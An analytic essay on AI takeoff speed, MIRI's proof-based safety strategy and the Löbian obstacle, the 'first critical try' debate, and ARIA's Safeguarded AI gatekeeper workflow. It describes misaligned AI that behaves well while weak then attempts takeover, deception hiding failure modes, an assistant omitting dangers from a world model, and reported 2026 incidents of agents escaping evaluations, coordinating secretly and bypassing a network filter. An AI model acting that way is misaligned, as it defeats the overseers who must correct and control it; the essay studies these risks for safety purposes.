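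A decisive strategic advantage does not strictly require a sudden takeoff, since a system could gain one over years if rivals did not catch up. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014) bases its call for caution on a more modest comparison with humans, whose intelligence allowed them to develop tools and strategies for controlling their environment. A superintelligent system could probably develop its own.

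Takeoff speed also has little effect on whether a mass movement gets the decades it needs. Campaigners can start long before takeoff, so the time they have depends on when dangerous AI arrives. If it arrives in forty years and then takes off within a day, they still have forty years. A sudden takeoff does hurt a movement, though, by removing the early accidents and visible advances that might persuade people to join.

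Yudkowsky's classification is least convincing where he treats the power of a single bad AI as a fact of nature that people cannot change. How much damage an attacker can do also depends on the target, and the staged strategy includes hardening infrastructure and institutions against hostile or faulty AI. Hardening might not work against a superintelligence, but people can affect how capable an AI would need to be to overwhelm everyone else.

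### What tests can miss

Yudkowsky's best-known example of misleading tests is a story, which he said may be apocryphal, about the US Army. Researchers wanted a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. They took 100 photographs of trees with tanks and 100 without, trained the network on half of each set, and found that it classified the other half perfectly. The Pentagon then tried it on new photographs, and it did no better than chance. The researchers had taken all their tank photographs on cloudy days and all the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

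The researchers had done the usual test on data the network had never seen, but it didn't help because that data shared an accidental feature with the training data. Yudkowsky argued that an AI's programmers would face the same difficulty on a much larger scale. While the AI is weak, making people happy might be its only way to produce smiling faces. A far more powerful version with the same goal might fill the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiles.

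Yudkowsky used this example to criticise Bill Hibbard's 2001 proposal to train machines to recognise human happiness and then make it their basic motive. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard objected that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework that separates an AI's motives from its means of achieving them, with one kind of neural network. Hibbard was right that his proposal did not depend on that kind of network. But a machine using any other learning method would still learn what happiness is from a limited set of examples, and those examples may not distinguish happy people from pictures of them.

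This gap between tested and untested situations does not depend on takeoff speed, and neither does the risk that an AI would behave well only while it was weak. A slower takeoff might allow a system to be tested in more situations, but the last and most dangerous one would still be new.

### The arithmetic of rewriting

Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that a self-improving AI might have to make a million changes to its code, one after another, without a catastrophic effect. They noted that an AI can learn from a failed tactic and try again, but if it damages its own goals, the damaged version makes the next decision.

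Preserving an AI's goals through many rewrites requires a very low error rate per rewrite. If each rewrite independently has a probability p of corrupting the goals, they survive n rewrites with probability (1 − p)^n. When p is 1 in 1,000, the goals have a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving one rewrite, a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000, and only about a 0.005 per cent chance of surviving 10,000. For a 99 per cent chance of surviving 10,000 rewrites, p has to be about one in a million, and for the same chance of surviving a million rewrites, about one in a hundred million.

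Testing can hardly establish error rates that low. To show with 95 per cent confidence that p is below one in a million, engineers would need about three million test rewrites without one error, and the tests would have to resemble the rewrites that the AI later made. A proof can cover every case in its model at once. Engineers following the build-first strategy therefore have a good reason, beyond ordinary caution, to require proof rather than rely on testing.

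This result depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent, though. Other patterns of error with the same starting risk of 1 in 1,000 give very different results.

| How errors arise | Chance that the goals survive 10,000 rewrites |
|---|---|
| Every rewrite carries an independent risk of 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% |
| The risk starts at 1 in 1,000 and halves every 100 rewrites | 87% |
| Every rewrite carries a risk of 1 in 1,000, and a separate checker catches 999 of every 1,000 errors | 99% |
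| The rewriting method has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being faulty, and otherwise makes no errors | 99.9% |

Errors might well become rarer as the AI becomes a better programmer, and many errors would share a cause. Engineers could also have an unmodified copy of the AI check every change. With good enough checks, the strategy would reach its target without any proof. But the checker in the table has to make mistakes independently of the AI it checks, and a copy is likely to miss the same errors.

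An argument about goal stability supports the pessimistic calculation. Yudkowsky and colleagues compared a goal-directed AI to Gandhi, who would refuse a pill he knew would make him want to kill people. They argued that most goals should be stable in the same way, provided the AI correctly predicts the effects of its changes. But this stability would also protect goals that had changed by accident. The AI would have no reason to change them back, so the losses would add up and few would be reversed.

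A formal proof still depends on its model, so 10,000 proofs that share one wrong account of the chip may all fail together. But proof can replace thousands of separate risks with a few shared ones that people can examine before launch. If there is a 1 per cent chance that some shared assumption is false, the goals have about a 99 per cent chance of surviving, however many rewrites follow.

### What the designers had to prove

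The belief in a sudden takeoff came before the demand for proof, and it first supported a plan based on error correction. In 2001 Yudkowsky forecast a takeoff in weeks or hours. He also considered programming errors nearly certain and wanted an AI that could recover from them. He thought the AI should want to learn what its programmers meant by good behaviour, and to correct its own faults as it learned. Its friendliness should survive these errors and even random bit flips in its memory.

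By 2006 Yudkowsky was using computer chips as his model. A manufacturer can't repair a chip with 155 million transistors after selling it, so engineers prove parts of the design correct beforehand. A person chooses the proof's intermediate results, a program works out the detailed steps between them, and a much simpler program checks every step. With a reliable checker, a proof of ten billion steps is as trustworthy as one of ten. Yudkowsky suggested that an advanced AI could both invent large changes to its own code and prove that they were safe.

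Yudkowsky and colleagues hoped to prove what an AI would try to do, given its knowledge, not whether it would succeed. For example, someone who inspects the chess computer Deep Blue can establish that it searches for winning positions, but cannot prove that it will beat Kasparov. The researchers thought strong guarantees were possible because the way a chip executes code is almost perfectly predictable.

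The proof would resemble a mathematical induction. The designers would first prove that the original machine has the intended goal and accepts a new version only after proving that that version has the same goal and the same acceptance rule. Each version could then safely approve the next. The designers would not have to foresee any particular rewrite, which matters because the later versions would be too complex for them to understand.

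In 2006 this suggestion had little theory behind it, and Yudkowsky wrote that he would not explore it in detail. By 2010 he and his colleagues were citing Gödel machines, theoretical programs devised by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that rewrite themselves only after proving that the change is an improvement. They described these machines as toy systems that researchers could extend step by step to less idealised settings.

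### The Löbian obstacle

The induction turned out to have a gap. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied machines that approve the construction of very similar machines, each of which approves the next, like a repeating pattern of tiles. They found that the most natural way to specify such a machine fails, and named the difficulty the *Löbian obstacle* after the logician Martin Löb.

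Suppose machine A takes an action only if it can prove, in a formal system T, that the action serves its goal. A considers building a faster machine B with the same goal, formal system and rule. To build B, A must first prove that whatever B does will serve the goal.

A can prove that B will act only after finding a proof in T that the action serves the goal. A must still infer "this action serves the goal" from "T proves that this action serves the goal". This inference amounts to trusting T, though it looks trivial.

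Löb's theorem, from 1955, rules out this step in general. If T is a consistent formal system that can handle basic arithmetic, then for any statement S, T can prove "if T proves S, then S is true" only when T can already prove S. A therefore cannot approve all of B's future proofs in advance. It would have to prove separately that each of B's actions was good, and if it could do that, it would have little need for B.

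A could avoid the problem by building a successor that uses a weaker system. Start with a system T₀, let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that T₀'s proofs are sound, let T₂ add the same assumption about T₁, and so on. A machine that uses T₂ can trust one that uses T₁, which can trust one that uses T₀. A machine that starts with T₁₀,₀₀₀ can therefore approve a chain of 10,000 rewrites. But each new version has to reason with a weaker system than the last, and the chain eventually stops, which is a strange limitation for a machine meant to improve itself.

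A could also accept any successor that follows the same rule, without proving that the rule leads to good actions. This would make approval easy, but A would abandon its own standard of acting only on a proof that the action serves the goal.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle in simple settings, but they considered the underlying problem only partly solved. Their extension to machines that reason about probabilities was crude, and they left open what rule such a machine should use to judge changes to itself. This seriously limits the strategy, because any AI that acts in the real world has to deal with uncertainty.

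The obstacle meant that the original plan, in which each version rigorously proves the next one safe, lacked a working theory even for idealised machines. Stable goals may still be possible. People trust arithmetic without having proved that it is consistent, and an AI might safely trust its own reasoning in a similar way. People who expected a sudden takeoff were not the only ones who worked on the problem. Christiano, who later argued for gradual progress, helped refine the results at a MIRI workshop in November 2012.

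### Karnofsky's objections

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, explaining why he did not recommend donating to the Institute. He asked readers to imagine that it had built a superintelligence, had a formal argument that the system's goals were friendly, and had shown the argument to a hundred of the most intelligent and qualified people in the world. Even then, he put the chance of a disastrous outcome at more than 90 per cent. He doubted that any team could specify the right goals.

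This objection concerns a part of the problem that goal stability does not address. Suppose the designers choose good goals with probability g, and the goals survive all the rewrites with probability s. The probability of a good outcome is then at most g × s. If g is 10 per cent, a proof that raises s from nearly zero to 99 per cent still leaves the probability of a good outcome below 10 per cent. If the designers choose the wrong goals, the proof helps preserve those goals.

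Yudkowsky and colleagues already had a partial answer in 2010. They suggested that an AI might learn human values by observing and questioning people, rather than from a complete list written by programmers, and might aim at what people would want if they knew more and could think for longer. This makes the programmers' task smaller, but they would still have to specify correctly how the AI should learn and from whom.

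Karnofsky also thought the Institute had neglected an easier option, which he called *tool AI*. Google Maps suggests a good route, and the driver decides whether to take it. A much more powerful system could work the same way, presenting plans without carrying them out. If so, nobody would need to launch a machine that could not be corrected. In his *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Yudkowsky answered that a driver can easily judge a route, but nobody could check all the consequences of a superintelligence's plan. The machine would have to select which consequences to report, and doing that well would require understanding what people care about. He was right that a tool leaves much of the problem in place. Still, a person can reject a tool's plan after reading it, and the build-first strategy gives up that chance at launch.

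A third objection was that the Institute's scenario required many specific things to be true. If each of the six assumptions in the table at the start had an 80 per cent chance of holding, and they were independent, the chance of all six holding would be only 26 per cent. They are not independent, since a sudden takeoff makes a decisive advantage more likely, for instance. A low combined probability also wouldn't show that AI is safe, because if takeoff is sudden and no proof is ready, the strategy fails and the danger remains.

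MIRI accepted a limited role for proofs in *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*, a 2013 article by its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser. The article argued that a proof can raise confidence in a system but cannot guarantee that it is safe. For example, in 1979 Michael Rabin proved that reading messages in his encryption scheme was as hard as factoring a very large number. The proof is correct, but it does not cover attackers who can get the system to decrypt messages of their choice and use the results to find the factors.

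This makes MIRI's claim more believable, but it weakens the case for a launch that nobody can reverse. Cryptographers can replace a broken scheme, while the build-first strategy assumes there will be no chance to replace the superintelligence. The disagreement continued at a meeting in October 2013, and MIRI (2014) published the transcript. Karnofsky opened by telling MIRI's staff that he often discussed their strategy with Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. He said they tended to think it was bad, but that he did not really know what MIRI was doing or why.

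### If no proof is ready

The build-first strategy works only if the proof is ready before anyone can build a superintelligence. Yudkowsky argued for starting early because the mathematics would take years and past technological revolutions had usually come with little warning. He gave no comparable reason to expect the work to finish in time. In 2006 he even thought that people were more likely to fail to solve the problem in time than the problem was to be unsolvable.

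Without the proof, the prospect of a sudden takeoff is a reason not to launch. The careful project would be running a system that it could not correct, whose goals might not persist, and that had enough power to make any mistake permanent. The project's good intentions would do little to help. Yudkowsky wrote that the only defence against a hostile AI of unlimited power was not to build it.

He nevertheless rejected a halt as a strategy. He argued that slowing a technology down would require a majority to cooperate, which would be difficult, and that stopping it altogether would usually require everyone to. He also thought that regulators could not control the necessary equipment, because computers were everywhere and people lacked only the knowledge to build AI. That last point is weaker now, because companies train the most capable AI systems in very large data centres, which are much easier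 to find and monitor than ordinary computers. A lasting halt would still be fragile. If it had a 5 per cent chance of breaking down each year, it would have a 60 per cent chance of lasting ten years and a 21 per cent chance of lasting thirty.

But even a fragile halt can be better than an unproven launch. Suppose the careful project has a 10 per cent chance of a good outcome if it launches without a proof, and a less careful rival would have a 1 per cent chance. If the project works for a halt instead, and the halt lasts with probability h, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is h + 0.01 × (1 − h). Working for a halt is then better than launching if h is above about 9 per cent. This comparison counts a lasting halt as a success, although a halt gives up the benefits of a Friendly AI.

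If a proof raised the project's chance of a good outcome to 90 per cent, a halt would be the better choice only if it were at least about 90 per cent likely to last. The expected speed of takeoff is the same with or without the proof. MIRI never completed such a proof and later favoured an international halt.

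## Whether gradual progress gives more than one try

The build-first argument assumed that a sudden takeoff would leave no time to correct the first superintelligence. Yudkowsky later restated the problem in a way that doesn't depend on takeoff speed. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, the reason he considered most important was that people have to get *alignment* right on the "first critical try". Alignment means that a powerful AI reliably pursues the goals people intended. If he is right, gradual progress may help people prepare, but they still have to succeed the first time.

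### What counts as a critical try

The *critical threshold* is the level of capability at which a *misaligned* AI, one with goals its builders did not intend, could take control and nobody could then correct it. The *first critical try* is the first time anyone runs a system above that threshold. One of Yudkowsky's examples of such a system is an AI that can get onto the internet without permission and build something smarter than itself on computers it hacks.

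Whether a system is above the threshold depends on what it could do if its goals were bad, whatever its actual goals are. Building a well-aligned system above the threshold is therefore a successful critical try, and its builders might never learn how close they came to failing. Other developers would soon make their own critical tries. Yudkowsky expected five more developers to be able to destroy the world within two years of the first. If six developers each make one critical try with an independent 90 per cent chance of success, the chance that all six succeed is 53 per cent.

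If AI capability keeps rising past a fixed threshold, some system has to be the first one above it, however gradual the rise. A slower rise gives people more systems to study shortly before that point. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every two months, and people can learn something useful about dangerous models only from those with at least a quarter of the threshold capability. If capability doubles every two years, it takes four years to go from a quarter of the threshold to the threshold, and people can study 24 models in that time. If it doubles every four months, they have eight months and can study four models. If it doubles every week, they have two weeks and can study one model at most.

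Yudkowsky wrote that people can gather all sorts of information from earlier systems that are too weak to kill them. He also thought that ordinary science would solve the problem if it had a hundred years and unlimited retries.

Christiano replied the same year in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He accepted that people have to succeed on the first critical try, but he thought Yudkowsky often moved from this claim to a much stronger one, that nobody can learn about alignment from experiments and failures beforehand. Researchers can already build small models of alignment failures, for instance, and work on understanding what happens inside a neural network. The two men therefore disagreed about how much people can know by the time they make that first critical try.

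### The 2025 dispute over "one shot"

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, wrote that humanity "only gets one shot at the real test". Clara Collier objected in her Asterisk magazine review, *More Was Possible*, that this claim requires a sudden takeoff, which the book hardly defends. She argued that people will have more than one shot if progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast. She took Yudkowsky and Soares to be assuming that present AI systems are too different from a superintelligence for anyone to learn about it from them.

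Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, answered Collier in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. He compared the situation to an asteroid that astronomers have noticed so late that there is time for only one attempt to deflect it. Engineers already have spacecraft and know a lot that would help, but they can't try again because a failure would kill everyone. Harms thought Yudkowsky's view was that current alignment work is insufficient, not irrelevant. A weak AI that tried to take over and failed might teach people something, but it wouldn't give them experience with an AI strong enough to succeed.

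The asteroid comparison shows that we can have relevant experience even if we get only one shot, so we can infer little about our chances of success from the number of shots alone. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a harmless asteroid and measurably changed its orbit. The same mechanics apply to a dangerous asteroid, so engineers can learn much of what they need from a safe one. Unlike an asteroid, a misaligned AI might start behaving differently once it is capable enough to win.

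Collier and Harms also disagreed about whether the book's takeover story contains a jump. Harms pointed out that the AI in the story, called Sable, cannot improve itself much until after it has disempowered humanity. Collier replied in the comments on his post that Sable still changes abruptly. It thinks for sixteen hours overnight, finds its first workable plan to escape its data centre, and begins to think in a way that its makers cannot follow with their monitoring tools. Another participant answered that the technical advances behind Sable were about as large as those between recent generations of real models, and that earlier AI systems in the story had already thought about how to avoid retraining.

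Yudkowsky and Soares give a real example of a safeguard that failed without any jump in capability. In late 2022, companies trained chatbots, in English, to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes. In 2024, users still found that asking for forbidden content in Portuguese helped them get around the training. A fairly small change in circumstances can expose a gap that ordinary tests missed. But users found this gap while chatbots were weak, and companies had ample opportunity to close it.

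The disagreement later narrowed. Collier explained that she saw a strong argument that gradual progress might keep people safe, not that it certainly would. She thought the book needed to rule out this possibility because it claimed that disaster was nearly certain. Harms agreed that the book does not show disaster to be certain, but he still considered it the most likely outcome even if progress is slow.

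The philosopher William MacAskill raised a related difficulty in his own exchange about the book. If alignment work is merely insufficient, he asked, how can anyone be confident that the total will be insufficient even when it includes work done with the help of AI systems near human level, and work done in any extra time gained by keeping those systems under control? This is a fair challenge, because claiming that the work will be insufficient requires an estimate of how much of the problem will be left at the first critical try.

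### The threshold can move

Collier also questioned whether any fixed level of intelligence would let an AI take over the world. She called takeover a "two-place function" because it depends on both the AI and the world it faces. She expected a wide range of capability in which AI systems outperform human experts but cannot defeat everyone else, and she thought the outcome in that range would depend on how people and other AI systems responded. The biologists she asked were very sceptical that anyone could design new organisms or molecular machines without many rounds of slow laboratory work, though takeover stories often include an AI that designs them quickly.

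If Collier is right, better defences can delay the first critical try. Suppose the best AI system has a sixteenth of the capability it would need to take over, and AI capability doubles every four months. If defences stay fixed, AI reaches that threshold in 16 months. If improving defences double the threshold every six months, AI takes 48 months to reach it. With a new model every two months, people get 24 models to study instead of eight. If the threshold doubles as often as AI capability does, AI never reaches it.

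The threshold can also fall, because an AI needs less capability to take control if companies and governments have already handed it their laboratories, weapons and computer networks. Christiano thought a takeover might come sooner if people let AI systems control armed robots. He also saw very little chance that humanity would keep meaningful control of its future if extremely powerful unaligned systems were running on a server farm. On his view, defences give researchers more time to work on alignment but can't replace that work.

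One commenter on Harms's post denied that there would be a first critical try. They compared AI to genetically engineered people who become slightly more capable with each improvement in the technology. Such people might gradually fill the top positions in companies and governments without staging a coup. In this view, no single AI release has to be perfectly aligned, because developers can correct its faults in later versions, as they did after Microsoft's chatbot Sydney became hostile to users in 2023.

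A second commenter replied that this objection works only if people can contain a failure at every step. Someone else added that the point of no return might come well before an AI visibly takes over. These replies seem right. In a gradual handover, no release may stand out as critical, but there can still be a time after which people can't take back control. If the systems in charge share a serious flaw at that point, the slow handover doesn't help, and mainly makes the first critical try harder to recognise.

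### Why a smooth rise can still hide a break

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the book's online supplement that an AI people can safely test operates "under a different regime" from one that could kill everyone. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Jakub Kraus (2025) objects that they don't make clear why the two regimes should be so sharply separated. He suggests they might be assuming a sharp rise in machine intelligence, like the one that separated humans from chimpanzees.

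An AI's motive to behave well while it is weak could cause an abrupt change in its behaviour without any such rise. Suppose a misaligned AI values a successful takeover at 1, a failed attempt at 0 and continued obedience at 0.6. It will try to take over only when it thinks its chance of success is above 60 per cent. If that chance rises smoothly from 5 to 95 per cent over several years, the AI will obey until the chance passes 60 per cent and then stop obeying. Tests run when the chance was 20 or 40 per cent would show good behaviour every time.

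MIRI's version of Yudkowsky's list includes problems that might first appear only when an AI has what looks to it like a way to successfully replace its programmers. Researchers can stage a fake opportunity of this kind for a weaker system, but Yudkowsky expected any fix trained that way to be shallow and to fail in a superintelligence.

The example assumes that the AI judges its chances accurately. An AI that overestimated its chances would act too early and fail, and its developers could learn from the attempt. Gradual progress makes such failures more likely because people would run many systems that are almost capable enough to take over, whereas a large jump in capability could skip that stage.

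### How much earlier trials can fix

A simple illustration with invented numbers separates the effect of having many trials from the effect of having trials that resemble the real thing. Call any way in which an AI could go badly wrong a *failure mode*. Let s be the share of failure modes that appear only above the critical threshold. Below the threshold, people run k informative trials, and each trial removes a fraction f of the remaining failure modes that can appear there. The share left at the first critical try is

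s + (1 − s)(1 − f)^k

Suppose each trial removes half of what it can reveal, so that f = 0.5.

| Trials before the crossing | Share left if s = 0 | Share left if s = 0.1 | Share left if s = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 55% | 80% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 11% | 61% |
| 12 | 0.02% | 10% | 60% |

Doubling the trials from six to twelve changes almost nothing when s is 0.1 or 0.6, because the first six have already removed nearly everything that trials can remove.

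Suppose there are 20 failure modes at the start, and each one that remains at the first critical try has an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. With no trials, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 12 per cent. Six trials raise it to 79 per cent if s is 0.1, but only to 28 per cent if s is 0.6. Gradual progress helps in both cases, but it makes success likely only when most failure modes show up early.

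A sudden takeoff mainly reduces k. Harms allowed for slow progress and remained pessimistic, so a shortage of trials can't be the main reason for his pessimism. Collier thought that what people learn from one generation of AI would largely carry over to the next. Harms and Collier therefore disagree more about s than about k. In 2022 Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about both, because Yudkowsky also expected a sharp gain in capability that would break many safeguards at about the same time.

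#### Evidence about s

Yudkowsky's list contains a rough argument for a large s. At some level of capability, an AI becomes able to fake good behaviour to deceive its programmers. If this problem arises about halfway through the order in which alignment problems naturally appear, around half of them first appear after it. He said the halfway point was a guess made in ignorance, so it is weak evidence for any particular number.

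Christiano thought the argument was misleading, because researchers can deliberately study deception in weaker systems. If they fail to solve it, they lose regardless of the other problems, but if they succeed, they can study the others. In the illustration, suppose s is 0.6 because deception hides half of all failure modes and another tenth appear only when an AI has a real opportunity to take over. Solving deception early would reduce s to 0.1 and the share left after six trials from 61 to 11 per cent. Christiano's answer doesn't address the last tenth, which no honest test of a weak system can produce.

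Yudkowsky and Christiano also read the history of human evolution differently. Natural selection favored people who had descendants, and for tens of thousands of years human desires led people to have them fairly well. Contraception and other inventions then weakened that connection very quickly by evolutionary standards. Yudkowsky took this as a warning that training can appear to work until late in the growth of intelligence. Christiano compared AI training with animal breeding instead, since developers can shape the process deliberately. He thought that humans bred for friendliness would quite likely stay friendly across the present range of human ability, though the breeding might fail far beyond it. Breeding is the closer comparison because developers can stop, inspect a system and change its training, but it doesn't show what would happen at the levels of intelligence that worried Yudkowsky.

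Christiano also argued that developers can keep training an AI as its intelligence gradually increases, so their methods don't have to carry over across a "drastic" shift from low to high intelligence. This suggests that s depends partly on the slope. A model only slightly more capable than the last should have fewer failure modes that nobody has seen. The argument is convincing for failures caused by greater skill, such as a monitoring tool that stops working as an AI's reasoning becomes more complicated. It is weaker for failures caused by the opportunity to win, because that opportunity can appear after a very small increase in capability.

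#### Whether people use the trials well

The fraction f matters as much as the number of trials. If each trial removes 10 per cent, rather than half, of the failure modes it can reveal, six trials leave 58 per cent of all failure modes even when s is only 0.1, which is nearly as bad as when most failure modes are hidden.

There are reasons to fear that f is low. Yudkowsky thought a problem that developers had suppressed with a patch might return when the AI became more intelligent. Christiano, who was more hopeful about the science, thought companies could probably build valuable products without solving alignment. An ordinary engineering failure forces a company to fix the cause because the product doesn't work, but an AI product with a hidden alignment problem may sell very well even if the company never fixes it.

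AI itself could raise f. Christiano expected that by the time AI systems could double the pace of AI research, they could also greatly speed up alignment research. If alignment research became four times as fast, the eight months before the threshold would allow as much work as 32 months at the old pace. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI able to find the needed techniques on its own would already be too dangerous to trust. Kraus found it hard to rule out an intermediate system that was useful enough to help and safe enough to use. Such a system would at least be easier to find during a gradual takeoff, when people have time to work with several generations of assistants.

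A mathematical proof can rule out failures that no trial has revealed, because it also covers AI systems more dangerous than any yet tested. But a mistake in the proof's model can also cause a failure, and years of successful trials with weaker systems might never expose that mistake.

### The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, *AI agents*, systems that carry out long tasks with little human help, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI. METR investigated the attack and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had taken part, after exchanging messages on an unauthorised message board. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during evaluations that people had set up wrongly.

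OpenAI strengthened its internal controls and stopped any work on its next model that did not meet them. Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations and suspended some of its riskier training environments. In September, however, an OpenAI agent got past a network filter during training and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would resume training its most capable models only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

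Someone who shares Collier's view can count these incidents as the informative trials that gradual progress is supposed to permit. Agents did something their developers had not allowed, the world survived, and the developers tightened their controls.

Someone who shares Harms's view can accept all of this and still regard the first critical try as a different test. The agents were far from able to take over the world, so nobody has yet seen how a system behaves when it can. METR concluded that the agents in the Hugging Face attack seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the evaluation's scoring program worked. Better isolation may stop similar agents from getting out, but it doesn't show what a more capable system would do if it expected a takeover to succeed.

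OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended and four days after Hugging Face had made it public. A delay that long was tolerable because the agents could not use the week to make themselves impossible to stop. The September escape suggests that the first round of changes left other routes open, so f was below 1, but two incidents are far too few to estimate f.

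The size of s remains uncertain under either reading of the incidents. Developers could get better evidence by writing down the failures they expect before testing each new model, then counting the serious failures they did not predict. If that count kept falling as models became more capable, it would support the view that lessons carry over from one generation to the next. The count would still leave out any failure that appears only when an AI has a real chance of taking control.

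## From gradual progress to deployment one domain at a time

If AI becomes useful well before it can take control, people have to decide what to do in the years between. Supporters of the staged strategy would use that time to prove AI systems safe for particular jobs, put them to work, and make the world harder to attack with the same methods. Dalrymple and colleagues supplied the technical framework in 2024, and Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, described the programme through which ARIA would fund the work. Put together, their argument has five premises:

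1. For some years, AI systems are useful but cannot yet escape human control.
2. Scientists can model some valuable domains accurately enough to prove things about them.
3. Each deployment earns back its cost and leaves better tools for the next one.
4. The same tools can make infrastructure and institutions harder to attack.
5. People finish this work before anyone runs a superhuman AI without such safeguards.

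The argument depends on a gradual takeoff mainly because it needs years of useful but controllable AI. If AI went from helpful assistant to superintelligence in a week, nobody would have time to build anything with the assistants. Learning from one deployment before starting the next also takes time.

Whether the work can be finished before uncontained superhuman AI arrives depends on when that AI arrives as well as on how fast takeoff is. A late takeoff would leave more time, but if it were also sudden, the AI available beforehand might be too weak to help much. Takeoff speed doesn't affect whether scientists can model a domain, since an electricity grid follows the same physics either way. It also doesn't affect whether a proof can remove security holes from a program.

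### What the 2024 documents say about speed

Dalrymple and colleagues write that nobody knows when AI will reach each of several levels of danger, and they do not forecast a gradual takeoff. They therefore recommend working simultaneously on easier methods, such as testing, and ambitious ones, such as proof, so that some protection is ready whenever people need it. They also worry that AI may improve faster than safety methods. The 17 authors work at universities, companies, research organisations and ARIA, and they endorsed a framework rather than a shared view of takeoff.

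They do expect developers to be able to build AI that is highly capable in one area and still safe. Writing proofs about software is slow, specialised work, so they would train an AI to do much of it at a near-expert level. The AI would interact only with a program that checks formal proofs, and would learn mathematics and computer science but little else about the world.

In the ARIA plan, the AI assistants that help write models and safety requirements stay at roughly human level, while the system that people eventually certify may be far above it. Developers could choose to keep the assistants at that level even if AI were improving quickly elsewhere. AI could therefore stay controllable for years through restraint as well as slow progress, but competitors would have to hold back too. Dalrymple wants the plan completed in less than 15 years, which is a condition for success rather than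 a prediction.

### A guarantee for every condition in a family

Developers usually test a model on a finite set of questions, estimate how often its answers are unsafe, and release it if the rate is low enough. Dalrymple objects that users will ask questions the developers did not think of, or connect the model to other software in new ways. He would prefer a guarantee of this form:

for every C in I, P(unsafe | C) ≤ p

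Here C is one set of conditions in which the system might start work, and I is the possibly infinite family of all such sets that the designers consider plausible. The guarantee is that for every C in I, the chance of an unsafe course of events is at most p.

This guarantee is stricter than a low average failure rate. Suppose the family has three members: an ordinary day, an ordinary storm, and a storm that cuts a major power line. A grid controller fails on 0.01 per cent of ordinary days, in 0.05 per cent of ordinary storms, and in 3 per cent of storms that cut the line. If storms cut the line on one day in a thousand and ordinary storms come on one day in a hundred, the controller fails on about 0.013 per cent of all days. It would pass a test that allowed an average of 0.1 per cent, but it would not meet a guarantee with p at 0.1 per cent. The designers do not need to know how often the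 line breaks to give the guarantee, which helps when nobody has a good estimate.

An acceptable p also depends on how many systems are in use. A yearly limit of 1 in 10,000 looks very safe for one system. If a thousand systems each failed independently at that rate, the chance of at least one failure in a year would be nearly 10 per cent.

The designers also have to define "unsafe". In Dalrymple's example, there must be less than a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone is harmed under the AI's control who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. This might suit a delivery robot. On an electricity grid, doing nothing could black out a city, so people who lost power under the AI's control might not count as harmed. Engineers would need a different comparison, such as what the present operators would have done.

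Dalrymple and colleagues rank safety specifications from 0, for no specification, to 7, for one that captures everything people might want in every context. Handwritten rules for limited properties are at level 3. The staged strategy can start with such rules, but a superintelligence that shaped the whole future would need a specification much closer to level 7.

### The gatekeeper workflow

The gatekeeper workflow starts with the world model, in which experts describe the relevant part of the world in a formal language. AI assistants extract equations from scientific papers, clean up data and suggest changes. People review every change. After representatives of the people affected have discussed how much risk is acceptable, the experts and their assistants write the specification in the same language.

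Next, developers train the system that will do the job. They start with a powerful general model and retrain or shrink it until it is easier to analyse. If the verification software finds a situation where the system breaks the specification, the developers can add that situation to the training data.

Another AI then searches for a proof that the trained system meets the specification throughout the family of conditions. As in chip design, people do not have to trust whatever finds the proof, because a much simpler program can check the resulting *proof certificate*. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, a proof checker can be written in a few hundred lines of code, so people can inspect all of it.

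If the checker rejects the certificate, the AI looks for another proof or the developers train the system further. If the checker accepts it, people deploy the system only after deciding that the benefits justify the remaining risk.

Checks can continue while the system runs. In one design that Dalrymple describes, the AI proposes an action, and a verifier has to confirm that a simple backup controller could still reach a safe state afterwards. If the verifier cannot confirm this in time, the backup takes over. Every approved action therefore leads to a recoverable state, so if the starting state is also recoverable, the backup can always reach safety, provided the model is accurate.

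MIRI hoped to use a similar induction for machines that rewrite themselves. The Löbian obstacle does not arise here, because the verifier never has to approve its own replacement.

The proof checker catches invalid proofs but not errors in the world model. An AI assistant with bad goals could leave a dangerous mechanism out of the model, and a later system could then exploit that mechanism even though its certificate is valid. Human reviewers would have to notice the omission, so the assistants must not be much better at hiding omissions than the reviewers are at finding them. Building and reviewing the world model is therefore the part of the workflow that depends most on AI that is capable but still controllable.

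### Balancing an electricity grid

Grid operators have to match electricity supply to demand from moment to moment. Wind and solar power make supply harder to predict, while batteries give operators more decisions to make. Dalrymple lists grid balancing among the possible early demonstrations, along with supply chains, clinical trials and mobile phone networks. He does not score it against his selection criteria, but it fits them well.

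| Criterion | How grid balancing fits |
|---|---|
| Scientists understand the main mechanisms and can measure them | The physics is well established, and most of the difficulty comes from the number of moving parts |
| Small errors in the starting data do not ruin predictions | Operators can predict supply and demand fairly well hours ahead, though much less well years ahead |
| The problem comes in many sizes | Teams can start with a village and one battery and work up to a national grid with millions of solar roofs |
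| People already have a way to do the job | Engineers can compare a new controller with existing forecasting and control software |
| Users need a very reliable system | A mistake could cut off homes and hospitals |
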